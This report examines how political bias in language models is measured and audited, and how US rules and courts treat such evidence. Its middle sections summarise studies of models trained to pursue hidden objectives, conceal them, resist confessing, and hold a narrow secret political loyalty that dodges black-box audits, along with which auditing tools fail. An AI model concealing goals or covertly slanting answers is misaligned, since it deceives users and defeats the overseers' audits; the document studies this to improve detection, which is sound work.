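The operator knows the size of the push and can calculate the change in the partisan score, α(v · w), but cannot tell from either figure how the answers will change. The correlations of 0.38 to 0.61 in the steered essays describe the relationship between steering and answers under fairly favourable conditions, with one kind of task and raters looking for slant. Goyal and Daumé point out that researchers have seldom tested whether steering changes only the intended property. They distinguish effects on fluency and unrelated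 abilities, effects on closely related behaviour, and failures that appear when the inputs change. A provider that reports only a lower bias score has not shown whether any of these occurred.

Steering is easiest to defend in an audit, where nobody relies on the steered text and the auditor can turn the steering off and check that the original answers return. To defend steering a public chatbot, a developer would need at least a record of every steering change that outsiders could verify, and tests of the chatbot's answers on tasks the developer was not trying to fix.

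## Blind audits of models with planted biases

Nobody knows how far Llama or Claude leans politically, so none of the measurements described above has a known error rate. To learn how often a method misses a bias or finds one that isn't there, researchers need models whose biases they already know. They can train a bias into a model, then ask people who haven't been told what it is to find it.

### Four teams and one model

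In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the quirks of reward models, the programs that rate answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not.

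Asking the model directly never worked. Sparse autoencoders helped some auditors find the objective by inspecting active features. But the teams that had autoencoders also had the training data, so the game doesn't isolate how much of the success was due to the autoencoders.

The game also used only one model, which did have a hidden problem. A team that suspected every model would have done well, so the game doesn't measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

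### Success rates by tool

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, making four versions of the model for each behaviour, or 56 models in total. The four versions combined two ways of teaching the behaviour (example conversations or documents describing it) with two kinds of training against confessing to it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every audit with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

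| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use activations. Text completion, for example, drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. These tools were no better than chat when the agent wrote its own prompts, and became effective only when a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for it.

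Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often produced false confessions, and the agent wasted time on them. On the easiest group of models, the five activation-based tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

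The scoring is lenient, since an agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An agent that ignored the model and listed ten common chatbot faults would sometimes succeed. Running the agent on the original Llama and counting how often its guesses matched a planted behaviour would show how much of the 35.5 per cent is luck.

### Planted political behaviour

Two of the 14 behaviours are political. One is scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation, and the other is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

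The strongest evidence for sparse autoencoders came from the regulation behaviour. In one version of the model, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. After seeing features for AI governance and criticism of government, the agent asked the model about AI policy, and the answers revealed the bias. However, with either of two prompting tools, the agent found it in 15 of 16 audits. Sheshadri and colleagues had also developed their tools using this behaviour in models trained the same way, so the tools may work less well on an unfamiliar model.

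Loyalty to a single politician can be much harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to encourage extreme actions in favour of one politician, but only when the user already held certain views. The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of suitable conversations. None of the five output-only techniques detected it when the auditor didn't know which politician was involved. When the auditor did know, the best technique succeeded 17 per cent of the time.

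An automated auditor with full information saw the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its audits of the trained models, but it also got loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its audits of the smallest model before any loyalty training. Pointed questions about a politician can evidently produce the appearance of loyalty. Any audit of favour towards a politician therefore needs to repeat its prompts with other politicians' names, as Lamerton and Roger did with four. Their trained model showed loyalty to the intended politician 18 per cent of the time and to the others 4 to 8 per cent.

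They didn't test any activation-based methods, so the failure of output tests here is no evidence that a representation audit would have succeeded.

A broad bias is easier to detect from outputs than a narrow one. *Don't Change My View* (2025) used system prompts to make a model believe in a conspiracy theory and let the belief influence its answers without mentioning it. An output-only method reliably detected the change from general political questions unrelated to the theory. Ordinary political lean is probably more like this than like a secret loyalty, since it affects answers on many subjects. Output tests may therefore work best on the kind of bias political auditors care about most.

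### What a tool adds to ten answers

A fair test of whether internal access helps auditors gives those with and without it the same questions and answers. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) did this with 720 small models. Each model made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts, using a secret rule that depended on one to four of those facts. An auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. Some auditors also received the output of one interpretability tool, run on the same ten cases.

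When the models gave no explanations, auditors predicted 75.0 per cent of decisions correctly from the ten answers alone and 74.9 per cent with a sparse autoencoder. The best tool, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact affected the decision, raised this to 79.7 per cent. When the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, an auditor who just read the explanations predicted 81.8 per cent correctly, more than with any internal tool.

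Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what internal access can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information the tool's output adds about the model's next answer, beyond what the auditor can get from the earlier answers, any explanation and the new question. If the auditor can already work out the next answer from these, both I and the gain are zero.

Most of the tools failed because they detected which facts were present rather than which ones the rule used. Signals from sparse autoencoders predicted whether a fact mattered no better than chance (AUC about 0.50), while the gradient methods scored above 0.79. A party probe has the same weakness, but an auditor could use the gradient method to estimate how much Bob's stated party changes the probability of a refusal or a caveat.

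### Reference feature atlases

In July 2026, Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, proposed a way to find features that set a model apart from its peers. They train one dictionary of features on several reference models at once. To audit a new model, they fit a linear map D that predicts its activations h from the features z, and keep whatever is left over:

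r = h − Dz

A second sparse autoencoder, trained on the remainder r, then extracts features that the reference models supposedly lack. Wu and Che used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen 2.5, and audited the omitted model each time.

To test the method on known cases, Wu and Che planted three objectives in each audited model: advertising an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the deity of a parody religion. The method ranked a feature for the planted objective first in every run. On Mistral, an ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked such a feature 12th on average, and a crosscoder 9th. Suppressing the top features while the model wrote reduced the planted behaviour from 100 per cent of answers to none, though they warn that suppression can also make answers generic.

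The search was not blind, because the auditor must already know how to bring the behaviour out. The ranking compares transcripts in which the model shows the behaviour with transcripts in which it doesn't. Someone with those transcripts could read them and notice the dessert adverts. An auditor willing to look through twenty features would also usually have found the objective with any of the three methods.

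The political result concerns Qwen. The leftovers contained a cluster of features for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that give less weight to individual rights. Wu and Che chose 20 prompts for each of two measures and generated 50 answers to each prompt:

| Measure | Before | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on political topics | 100% | 64% |
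| Law-and-order framing of social issues | 100% | 42% |

Answers about maths, code, recipes and weather hardly changed. This is decent evidence that the features affect how Qwen writes about politics, and it is stronger evidence than a probe score because the intervention changed the outputs.

This isn't evidence of unequal treatment, because neither measure compares two political sides. An auditor would need to know whether Qwen applies law-and-order framing to a left-wing protest more often than to a right-wing one. The controls are also weak, since testing on a recipe doesn't establish whether the intervention leaves already balanced political answers unchanged. Wu and Che looked for political prompts on which Qwen was neutral by their measures and found none. They have withheld the prompts, so outsiders can't check the selection.

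Using reference models also raises the problem of the neutral point again, because any mechanism they share will look normal, as Wu and Che acknowledge. All four reference models in Qwen's atlas had Western training. If all four lean left, a left-leaning model will fit the atlas well and a balanced one may stand out. The atlas also left 73 per cent of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained, so that remainder includes much besides what makes Qwen politically unusual.

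### Probes that learn the wrong property

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property its makers intended. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes for truth or deception on examples where truth conflicts with something else. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule and the false answer, "[11]", followed it, so a probe that rates "[11]" as more truthful is detecting obedience to the instruction. The other two tests set truth against how likely the model was to write the answer, and against the beliefs of a character it was playing. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests.

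Their own probe, whose training data included true answers that broke instructions, passed all three. Better training examples can therefore remove a confusion, but only if someone has thought of it. A political audit can easily overlook one, as Tam's formal-style feature shows, because it looked Republican.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried various methods of getting Llama 3.1 8B to separate true political statements from false ones without training on accuracy labels for these statements. The statements were labelled for both accuracy and political stance, and the two labels were unrelated. Most of the methods separated left from right instead, because that difference was more prominent in the model. This casts some doubt on Kozlowski and colleagues' truth probes, which may have marked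 liberal claims as true partly because they were liberal.

Even a probe for the right property can produce many false positives on new material. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) studied probes for harmful requests. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also didn't work on another. The political equivalent would be to set the threshold for "conservative" on tweets and apply it to essays.

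### Features with gaps

A researcher who labels a feature from the texts that activate it can't see the texts that should have activated it but didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, and counted how often the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, only 82 (about 6 per cent) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer. But a researcher can't tell from a feature's label whether it is one of the 82. The average response rate also fell as the dictionaries got larger.

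One cause is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a "taxation" feature might respond to income tax but not to carbon taxes, which have their own feature. If left-wing texts mention carbon taxes more often, an auditor who relied on the "taxation" feature would wrongly conclude that the model represents tax less strongly when it writes for the left. Retraining the dictionary can change which features split in this way, as the low overlap between Paulo and Belrose's runs suggests.

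*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a sparse autoencoder's features reflect the model at all. It compared fully trained autoencoders with ones in which some parts stayed at or near random values during training. The partly random versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits. Good scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence that a feature is real, though this doesn't prove that trained features are meaningless.

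In artificial data with 3,200 known features of very different frequencies, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. TopK, which Tam used, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the features the autoencoders found were among the most frequent. An auditor studying rare political subjects should therefore train the dictionary on text where those subjects are common, as Tam did with congressional tweets, but must then consider what else is peculiar to that text.

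Labels are also limited because, as Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, a description of the texts that activate a feature doesn't show what changes in the model when the feature is switched off.

### Deliberate and accidental bias

How researchers plant a behaviour may affect whether an audit finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

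Some models were still much harder to audit than others. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 16.3 per cent for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers, and 10.8 per cent when Szablewski and colleagues mixed the quirk into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how an unintended bias might arise. Most of the better results also required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk. No such version exists for a political lean that the model picked up gradually in training.

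*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps to find planted behaviours will also help with natural ones. Political lean affects many answers, so output tests can detect it more easily than a planted behaviour. But unlike a planted behaviour, it may come from thousands of slightly slanted training examples, and then there may be no "left-wing" feature for a sparse autoencoder to find.

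### A blind test for political bias

Auditors did not have to tell left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced models apart in any of these experiments. Such a test is feasible. Hu and colleagues mention PoliTune, a 2024 project that produced two models with opposing politics by training one on left-leaning preference data and the other on right-leaning preference data.

The organisers could start with OLMo 2 and add two other model families. They would use PoliTune's method to give some copies an obvious tilt. To imitate a diffuse, accidental lean in others, they would repeat the original preference training with a small share of the political judgements reversed, so that the raters seem to favour one side slightly. The untilted copies need just as much extra training, on balanced political text, so that auditors can't identify the tilted ones from signs of retraining. Some untilted copies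 should also be trained to write in a style that one party favours, to catch auditors who mistake style for politics.

The starting model may already lean, so the organisers need to check that models labelled "untilted" really are. Human raters from both parties could read a large, secret sample of each finished model's answers, and the organisers would keep only the models that the raters place clearly on the left, on the right or in neither group. Outputs are an appropriate basis for the correct labels because they are what users receive. But with unlimited prompts, auditors could always find those labels eventually by testing outputs alone. The organisers should therefore limit the number of prompts, and include some models whose tilt appears only late in a conversation or only for users who reveal their party.

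Two groups of auditors would then examine the same models with the same number of prompts, one with access to activations and the other without. Suppose the results for 40 tilted and 60 untilted models were as follows (all numbers invented):

| Auditors | Tilted: right side named | Tilted: wrong side named | Tilted: missed | Untilted: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 26 | 1 | 13 | 3 |
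| Outputs and activations | 31 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The auditors with activations found five more tilted models than those without, but also wrongly flagged nine more untilted ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common tilted models are. If 100 out of 1,000 models were tilted, the auditors without activations would flag about 112 models, of which about 65 (58 per cent) would be tilted. The auditors with activations would flag about 265, of which about 78 (29 per cent) would be tilted.

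The second group may simply have been more willing to call a model biased. Each auditor should therefore give the probabilities that each model leans left, right or neither way, so that the organisers can compare the groups at the same rate of false alarms. If the second group still finds more of the biased models at that rate, internal access has helped it detect bias.

The test also needs many more untilted models than audit experiments have so far used. An auditor who raises no false alarms on 20 untilted models could still have a long-run false-alarm rate of 14 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, the auditor would have to examine 59 untilted models without a false alarm. A court or regulator that asks for an error rate may want an even lower one.

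## What US regulators ask of a politically neutral model

Two sets of US rules could lead a developer to produce evidence that its model is politically neutral. One is in force and governs the AI that federal agencies buy. The other is a proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, and concerns any company that markets AI. Whether a representation audit would help depends on what someone has to prove, which could be a fact about the model's output, the developer's intent, or a mismatch between the product and the company's promises.

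### An order about intentions

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates them for agencies. The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the ideological neutrality principle, models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless the user prompted the judgments or can readily see them.

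The word "intentionally" means that compliance depends on the developer's intent as well as the model's output. Suppose two developers sell chatbots that write worse op-eds for Bob, who opposes a carbon tax, than for Ann, who wants one. The first developer told its raters to mark down arguments against climate policy. The second hired raters in a city where most people like carbon taxes, and never checked what effect this had. Bob gets the same poor op-ed from both chatbots, but only the first developer has clearly broken the rule against intentional bias. The principle also says that models must not "manipulate" responses in favour of a dogma, which might cover the second developer too, although manipulation usually implies a purpose.

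An auditor can't use activations to distinguish these two developers, just as an auditor can't use them to identify who made a censored model silent. The auditor could distinguish the developers by reading the written instructions to the raters.

A political steering vector in the running system would be better evidence of intent, because someone has to choose the texts that define its direction and how strongly to apply it. They might say they were correcting a political lean rather than adding one, but the change would still be deliberate.

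An in-house representation audit could also show what a developer knew. If staff reported a leftward offset to their managers and the developer released the model anyway, a government lawyer would want to see the report. Knowing about a lean is different from intending it, and the offset might be an artefact. But a rule that depends on intent still gives a cautious developer a reason not to run the audit.

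### What agencies have to collect

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued memorandum M-26-04, which puts the order into practice, on 11 December 2025. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which must include a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. New contracts for language models need terms on compliance. Agencies should add such terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise.

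An agency must ask for four things with every purchase: an acceptable use policy, a model card (or a system or data card), guidance for users, and a channel for feedback. The card summarises the model's training, known risks and test scores. A general inbox is enough for the feedback channel. A vendor could supply all four for a badly slanted model if the card reported no political test.

An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, can request further information:

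| Subject | What Vought suggests requesting | Room for evidence from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Training and instructions | Steps affecting factuality, system prompts, content filters, adversarial testing, training done abroad, changes made to satisfy other governments | Little, since the agency is asking what the developer did |
| Evaluations | Results and methods of bias tests, such as prompt pairs, and benchmark scores | Some, since a vendor could include a representation audit |
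| Controls for the agency | Adjustable instructions, tools for comparing outputs, citations of sources | None |
| Changes by resellers | Added system prompts, fine-tuning, filters and similar controls | Some, since activations could reveal undeclared steering |

The list only gives examples, so an agency could also ask for a representation audit. But Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. Without the weights or some other access to the running model, an agency can't compute activations itself, so it would have to accept the vendor's summary of an in-house audit, including the vendor's choice of neutral point. Many agencies also buy through resellers, who may know little more about the model than the agency does.

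Agencies can examine open-weight models without asking anyone for access. But the memorandum doesn't oblige them to apply its requirements to models they acquire under a free, open-source licence, and only recommends that they do their own checks before use. The formal requirements therefore apply mainly to the models that agencies are least able to examine internally.

Vought tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, which helps an agency terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. A vendor that fixes the problem when asked is much safer.

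### An agency's contract clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to its contracting officers, shows how an agency turns these principles into contract terms. The letter covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function. It excludes management and operating contracts for now because applying the policy to research is complex. Outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories under these contracts.

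The attached clause changes what the government has to prove. By default, a contractor's system must not "systematically favor or disfavor" one party, ideology or viewpoint. This says nothing about intention, so the developer with the careless raters could be in breach. (A later paragraph does forbid *intentionally* embedding partisan framing in answers to general questions, but as an additional duty.)

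Contractors must test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and re-verify compliance every year. They must also give notice of changes to the model likely to affect its neutrality. If the department finds a material failure, it can demand that the contractor correct it at its own expense within a set period. After that, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation, or terminate the contract. The clause also applies to subcontractors.

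The clause doesn't make clear who writes the test prompts, which it describes as both contractor-provided and government-defined. It also allows a lean when the user explicitly requests a particular perspective. The neutrality requirement clearly applies to Carla's question about whether a carbon tax is a good idea, but this exception may exempt Ann's and Bob's requests, which each ask for one side of the argument. Many of the prompt pairs that contractors are likely to use do the same. The sensible reading, which the clause should state, is that the model may argue Bob's side when he asks, but may not argue it less well than it argues Ann's.

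It also gives no threshold for "systematically". Suppose a contractor runs 400 pairs and the model treats the two sides unequally in 30 of them, with the conservative side worse off in 20 and the progressive side in 10. If each unequal result were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 10 per cent of the time. With 60 unequal results split 40 to 20, the chance would be about 1 per cent. A contracting officer has to decide which of these results is a breach, and needs the counts for each side to do so. A vendor that reports only an overall even-handedness score leaves those counts out.

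Default behaviour means what the system does for its users, so its activations do not directly determine whether there is a breach. A partisan score of 0.169 would not put Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in violation of the clause if its answers were balanced, and a contractor could not use a score of zero to defend a model that gave slanted answers. A contractor might still use a representation audit to find topics to include in its test prompts.

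Only one requirement in the letter might call for internal evidence. Before seeking bids, the office that wants the system must assess its likely impact, and the assessment must address "explainability requirements", which the letter doesn't define. An official could read the phrase as a request for evidence from the model's activations, but could equally decide that a chatbot meets the requirements by citing its sources.

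A contractor that learns of a bias and corrects it by steering the model could breach the accuracy terms of the same contract. The clause allows adjustments to the model, which could include steering, but it also requires safeguards against fabricated content, and Tam's steered Llama produced fabricated quotations from politicians.

### A promise the FTC reads into advertising

The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026. The agency's earlier work on AI mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). This proposal concerns companies that alter the answers their products give people. It applies Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

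According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC believes AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems are designed to achieve users' stated objectives faithfully and accurately, within the limits of technology and resources. On this view, consumers reasonably expect answers free of hidden ideological aims, and a company that trains its model to pursue such an aim without telling them is probably deceiving them.

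Disclosure can prevent the deception. A company may sell a progressive or conservative chatbot if its customers know what they are getting. But a sentence buried in the terms of service isn't enough. The disclosure has to be more prominent and persistent the further the product departs from what people expect.

The Commission has a reasonable case for acting against secret steering. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) notes the Commission's evidence that users accept more than 90 per cent of answers without checking them. Someone who reads one slanted answer at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern. Sayyed criticises much of the proposal but agrees that a company's motive is irrelevant to whether it deceived anyone. A company that slants its chatbot's answers to protect its reputation can mislead users as much as one that does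 so out of conviction.

The FTC voted 2–0 to publish the proposal and took comments until 31 July (FTC, 2026). At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final version would not be law. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can give. The FTC would still have to bring a case under Section 5 and persuade a court.

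### Objections from both directions

The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), they argue that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They compare it to a policy for newspapers that few people would call consumer protection. An agency would announce that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer.

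The three groups also argue that a language model has no unaltered state that a developer could restore. A pretrained model is of little use as a chatbot, and to turn it into one, a developer has to choose which answers to reward. This is the neutral-point problem again, and it is a serious problem for calling a model "distorted", since the word implies an undistorted original. It is less of a problem for a claim that a company broke a specific promise. The groups accept that ordinary deception law may apply if a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another.

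The main disagreement is about how specific the promise has to be. The Commission infers one promise for the whole industry from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner". Sayyed replies that the law treats much such language as puffery, meaning boasts that no sensible customer takes literally, and that the FTC's own rules call for surveys or similar evidence when an implied claim isn't clear from the advertisement. The three groups add that xAI advertises Grok as "truth-seeking" while Anthropic advertises Claude as safe, accurate and secure, which are different promises. The critics are more convincing, because people's reliance on chatbots doesn't show what they believe about how companies train them.

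The proposal is also lopsided. According to Sayyed, its examples of suspect aims include equity, correcting historical injustices and "left-wing ideology", while it exempts some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits without explaining why those don't deceive anyone. An even-handed statement would have included a company that secretly trains its model to oppose equity alongside the one that secretly promotes it. The three groups warn that a later Commission could use the same power against a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccines.

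Some critics share the administration's dislike of state AI laws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees in its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) that a patchwork of state rules is harmful, and counts more than 1,800 pending AI laws, most of them in the states. But it objects to what it calls "algorithmic speech policing" by a federal agency, and wants Congress to write a national framework.

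The proposal covers state law because a second order, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, told the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter truthful outputs. The Commission suggests that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict with Section 5, and names Colorado's AI act. Sayyed answers that a company could obey both by following the state law and telling its customers that it does. The conflict also has little to do with political even-handedness. According to the three groups, the Colorado law will apply from January 2027 to automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, and requires documentation and notices.

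### Proving that a promise was broken

To win a case on this theory, the FTC would need to show what a company promised and that it designed its system to do something else. The company's reasons for doing so wouldn't matter. A footnote in the proposal distinguishes steering by design from hallucinations, the false statements that models make because of technical limits. A political lean that a model picked up from its training data without anyone noticing would be hard to fit into this theory, unless the company had explicitly promised that the model had none.

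How much activations could contribute to an audit depends on the promise being checked. The first three claims below are invented, and the last is one of the slogans the FTC quotes.

| Claim | Evidence that it is false | Would activations help? |
|---|---|---|
| "Equally good help for left and right" | Worse answers to one side's requests | Only in choosing which requests to test |
| "We never adjust our model's politics" | Training instructions, system prompts, a steering vector | Yes, if the adjustment happens while the model runs |
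| "No political bias, even on the inside" | A valid internal measurement | Yes, if people accept the definition and the neutral point |
| "Meet your thinking partner" | None, because the claim is too vague | No |

A claim about the model's internal representations would be the riskiest for a company to make. The FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims, and it has acted against a company over the stated accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. A developer that advertised a partisan score of zero from a probe of its model would need evidence that zero is neutral and that the probe measures politics rather than style. Nobody has measured how often such probes are wrong about political lean, so the developer could be accused of deception even if its chatbot treated everyone fairly.

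Ordinary records are likely to be more useful than activations for checking claims about adjustments to a model. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggests that companies consider whether they properly document their decisions about steering and optimisation. Proper documentation will include much of what an investigator would want to know.

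It is uncertain whether the practice exists on any scale, and TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, questions whether the FTC could prove that it does. Sayyed points out that the proposal's main evidence is a single news report about remarks by an Anthropic employee, and suggests that the FTC first use its power to demand information from companies. That would be a better start than probing a model's internal representations, because an investigator who found a political lean in them would still have to show that the company had put it there.

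### Disclosure without a verdict

Several critics would rather have companies disclose facts about their models than have an agency judge the models' answers. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think a requirement to publish system prompts might survive a First Amendment challenge, because the text already exists and publishing it doesn't force a company to profess a belief. Executive Order 14319 lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt. Disclosing the prompt is a sensible minimum, but it would not reveal a political lean that came from training or from a steering vector.

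The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, wants Congress to go further and require companies to publish their specifications for how they intend their models to behave. It argues that the public should know where a company sets its "ideological dial", though the government shouldn't decide the setting.

A legislator might want to make companies publish a partisan score because it looks like a reading from such a dial, but the law on compelled disclosure is a substantial obstacle. The government can generally make a business disclose information about its products if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". The projection of an activation onto a given direction is a fact, but an offset also depends on someone's judgment about where neutral lies, which people in the two parties could reasonably dispute. The three groups already consider ordinary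 AI benchmarks too unreliable to require companies to publish them, and political probes have been tested much less.

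## A probe score offered as evidence to a regulator

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a chatbot built on an open-weight model and advertises that it gives Democrats and Republicans equally good help. An auditor complains to the FTC that the chatbot favours Republicans. The only evidence comes from a probe trained on congressional tweets. The probe's average partisan score across 500 of the model's political answers was 0.20, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.22.

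US federal courts have criteria for expert evidence of this kind. For much of the twentieth century they used the Frye test, which *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (2019) describes as admitting scientific evidence only if the scientific community generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for screening expert evidence. It suggested that they consider whether a technique is testable and has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether experts generally accept it. Judges weigh these factors together, so a technique can pass without satisfying all of them.

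Daubert doesn't bind an agency deciding whether to investigate or an official choosing a vendor. It would matter if the FTC took the company to federal court, and its questions are worth asking in any setting. The auditor might not be able to avoid them by submitting the score without an expert to defend it. According to *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require AI-generated evidence submitted this way to meet an equivalent standard of reliability. A rules committee approved the proposal in June 2025.

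### The filing under the Daubert factors

The auditor could test the claim that the chatbot favours Republicans by sending it matched requests from both sides and comparing the help it gives, but hasn't done so. The auditor also hasn't checked whether the model's recipes score 0.20 too, which would be easy to do and could defeat the complaint. The recipes may well score that high, since most of Llama's 0.169 came from a constant shared by every text.

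Peer review lends the filing little support. Reviewers have examined linear probes as a general technique, but the dispute is about using this probe on this model and treating a score of zero as politically neutral.

Nobody has measured how often the method labels a balanced model as biased, because no blind audit has yet mixed biased models with balanced ones. The confidence interval does not provide this error rate. It describes how much the average would vary if the auditor collected another 500 answers, and it does not test whether zero is neutral. The probe's accuracy on tweets does not provide the rate either, because it measures only how well the probe sorts tweets. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) warns that many AI tools can fail the Daubert standard because they lack thorough independent validation.

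No standards govern the measurement either. The auditor was free to choose the tweets, the layer and the neutral point. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) suggests what a standard could look like. It scores watermarks, the hidden marks meant to identify AI-written text, on a 60-point scale with three mandatory gates. The criteria are based on the Daubert factors and a US guide to digital forensics. A standard for political probes should make a justified neutral point one of its gates, so that high scores on other criteria can't make up for an unjustified one.

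General acceptance depends on which claim experts are asked to accept. The published studies support the claim that probes can read political party from a model's activations, but none shows that a positive score means the model gives Democrats worse help. That inference leaves a very wide gap between the data and the conclusion, and in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when that gap is too great.

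Controversy alone can keep a technique out of court. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes a murder case in which prosecutors withdrew evidence from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that locates gunshots, seemingly because they feared a ruling against its validity. It also points out that requiring peer review and general acceptance can block evidence *against* an algorithm. A regulator who isn't bound by Daubert shouldn't reject political probing just because it is new, but the missing error rate is a much better reason to reject it.

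### Relevance, repetition and gaming

The Daubert opinion also requires evidence to fit the question in dispute. Its example is the phase of the moon, which can help establish whether a night was dark but, without further proof, not whether somebody behaved irrationally that night. Similarly, the partisan score may help establish that the chatbot's answers resemble Republican tweets in some respect, but it has no established connection with the equally good help the company promised.

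An opponent should be able to repeat the measurement. The company's expert would need the exact model version, the system prompt, the 500 requests and answers, the probe's weights, the layer and the code. With these, the expert can check the arithmetic. The expert can also start again with different labelled texts, such as speeches, and a different random seed, which is a harder and more useful test. If the score changes sign, the original result depended on the auditor's choices.

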